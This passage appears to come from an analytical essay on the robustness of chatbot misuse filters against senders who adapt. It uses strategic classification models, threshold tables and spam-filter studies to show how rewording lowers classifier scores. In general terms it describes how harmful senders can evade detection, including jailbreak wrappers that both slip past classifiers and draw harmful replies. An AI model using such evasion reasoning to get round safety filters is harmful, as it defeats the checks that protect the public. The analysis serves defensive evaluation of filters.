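The best threshold depends on whether both groups move or only harmful senders do. When both move, it stays at the midpoint between the means until $\varepsilon$ reaches $d/2$, as Frank (2024) shows in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. Beyond that, an operator does best by flagging everything or nothing. When only harmful senders move, the best threshold falls from 1 towards 0 as $r$ grows from 0 to 2. The second case better describes a misuse filter, since benign users have no reason to make their requests look harmful.

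*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) also lets only one side adapt, but it limits the average change over a long series of inputs. Its "security margin" is the largest average change at which a defender can still make both error rates shrink to 0 by collecting more inputs. This margin equals the earth mover's distance, the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other, which is 2 in the running example. A harmful sender who can lower scores by more than 2 on average can copy the benign distribution, and then no number of inputs will let the defender detect them.

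### A fixed filter after senders adapt

A small overlap on past inputs shows that some rule would have worked well on those inputs, but it doesn't show how well the best rule, or the filter already in use, would work against senders who adapt.

Suppose 99% of past harmful inputs and 1% of benign ones contain a telltale phrase. Independently of the phrase, 80% of harmful inputs and 20% of benign ones ask about a certain laboratory step. People who send harmful inputs can easily drop the phrase, but they can't get what they need without asking about the step.

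| | $J$ |
|---|---|
| Best possible on past inputs | 0.98 |
| Best guarantee against senders who can change the phrase | 0.60 |
| Phrase filter once senders have changed it | 0 |

On past inputs, the best rule flags the phrase and ignores the step, and the overlap is only 0.02. Once harmful senders use the phrase exactly as often as benign users do, that rule flags 1% of both groups. A rule that flagged the step would have a $J$ of 0.60 both before and after this change. Training on past inputs would favour the phrase. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested may have the same weakness, because they seem to have learned how harmful requests are usually worded.

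In the running example, the old threshold stays much closer to the best guarantee:

| Senders can lower scores by | Best $J$ on past inputs | Best guaranteed $J$ | $J$ of the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.383 | 0.341 |
| 1.5 | 0.683 | 0.197 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0 | −0.136 |

Dohmatob warns against confusing the quantities in the last two columns. The gap between them is how much an operator could gain by switching to the most robust rule. With the telltale phrase, the operator could get the full possible gain, but here switching would gain almost nothing because the senders can change the only signal the filter has.

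### Limits on disguise

These calculations depend on how far senders can lower the scores of harmful requests. One reply to the more pessimistic results is that disguising a request takes effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which the operator publishes a classifier and people then change their inputs if getting accepted is worth more to them than the effort of the change. If getting a harmful request through is worth $v$ units of effort to the sender, and lowering its score by 1 takes $k$ units, the sender will lower it by at most $v/k$. A filter could therefore stop people who are only curious but fail to stop those with the most to gain.

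In this model, benign users can change their inputs too. Suppose those in the running example would also lower their scores by up to 1 to get past the filter. The operator could then set the threshold at 0, which would let through everyone with an original score below 1 and block everyone else. $J$ would return to 0.683, but the 34% of benign users who score between 0 and 1 would have to reword their requests. Adaptation weakens the filter when harmful senders try harder than benign ones, which seems likely for people who really want something dangerous.

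Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them labelled as spam. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and its assumptions about the difficulty of adapting were partly wrong. But the researchers simulated the adaptation, and they call the values they chose for its difficulty "rather arbitrary". The experiment supports planning for adaptation, but it doesn't measure how hard disguise is for a real spammer, let alone for someone trying to misuse a chatbot.

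Later work often uses a cost function chosen for convenience. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two lists of numbers are relative to how much those numbers normally vary. That distance doesn't measure whether a reworded request for a poison would still get a usable answer. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) more realistically assumes that the operator doesn't know the cost functions and sees only the altered inputs.

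A harmful request may also lose its use if the sender changes it too much. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware, which is pointless without the link. The argument is strong for spam because a person has to read the message and act on it. It is weaker for chatbots because a disguised request has to make sense only to the model. The jailbreak wrappers that Luo and colleagues tested, for example, made harmful requests harder to detect and also drew more harmful replies. Those wrappers were meant to overcome the model's refusals, not to fool the classifier, so a sender trying to do both might find it harder.

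Operators can also adapt by retraining the filter or by using context and account history that a sender can't easily fake. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) studies a repeated game in which a spam filter learns from messages whose senders respond to each new version. The paper notes that spammers want to reach an inbox and have no interest in damaging the filter for its own sake, which makes them less dangerous than a pure adversary. The goal is for the filter to do nearly as well as the best fixed rule in hindsight, after allowing for how senders would have responded to that rule. Achieving this doesn't help much if even the best fixed rule is poor, as in the lower rows of the last table.

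Most people who misuse a model may not adapt their inputs to avoid the filter. If only one harmful sender in ten lowered their scores by 1, the old threshold in the running example would miss 19.3% of harmful inputs instead of 15.9%. It is plausible that few senders adapt, but an operator can't easily check, because the filter doesn't flag successful disguises. The average miss rate could also understate the harm if the few who adapt are the most dangerous. To find out how well a deployed filter detects disguised inputs, an operator needs testers who change their inputs in response to its decisions.
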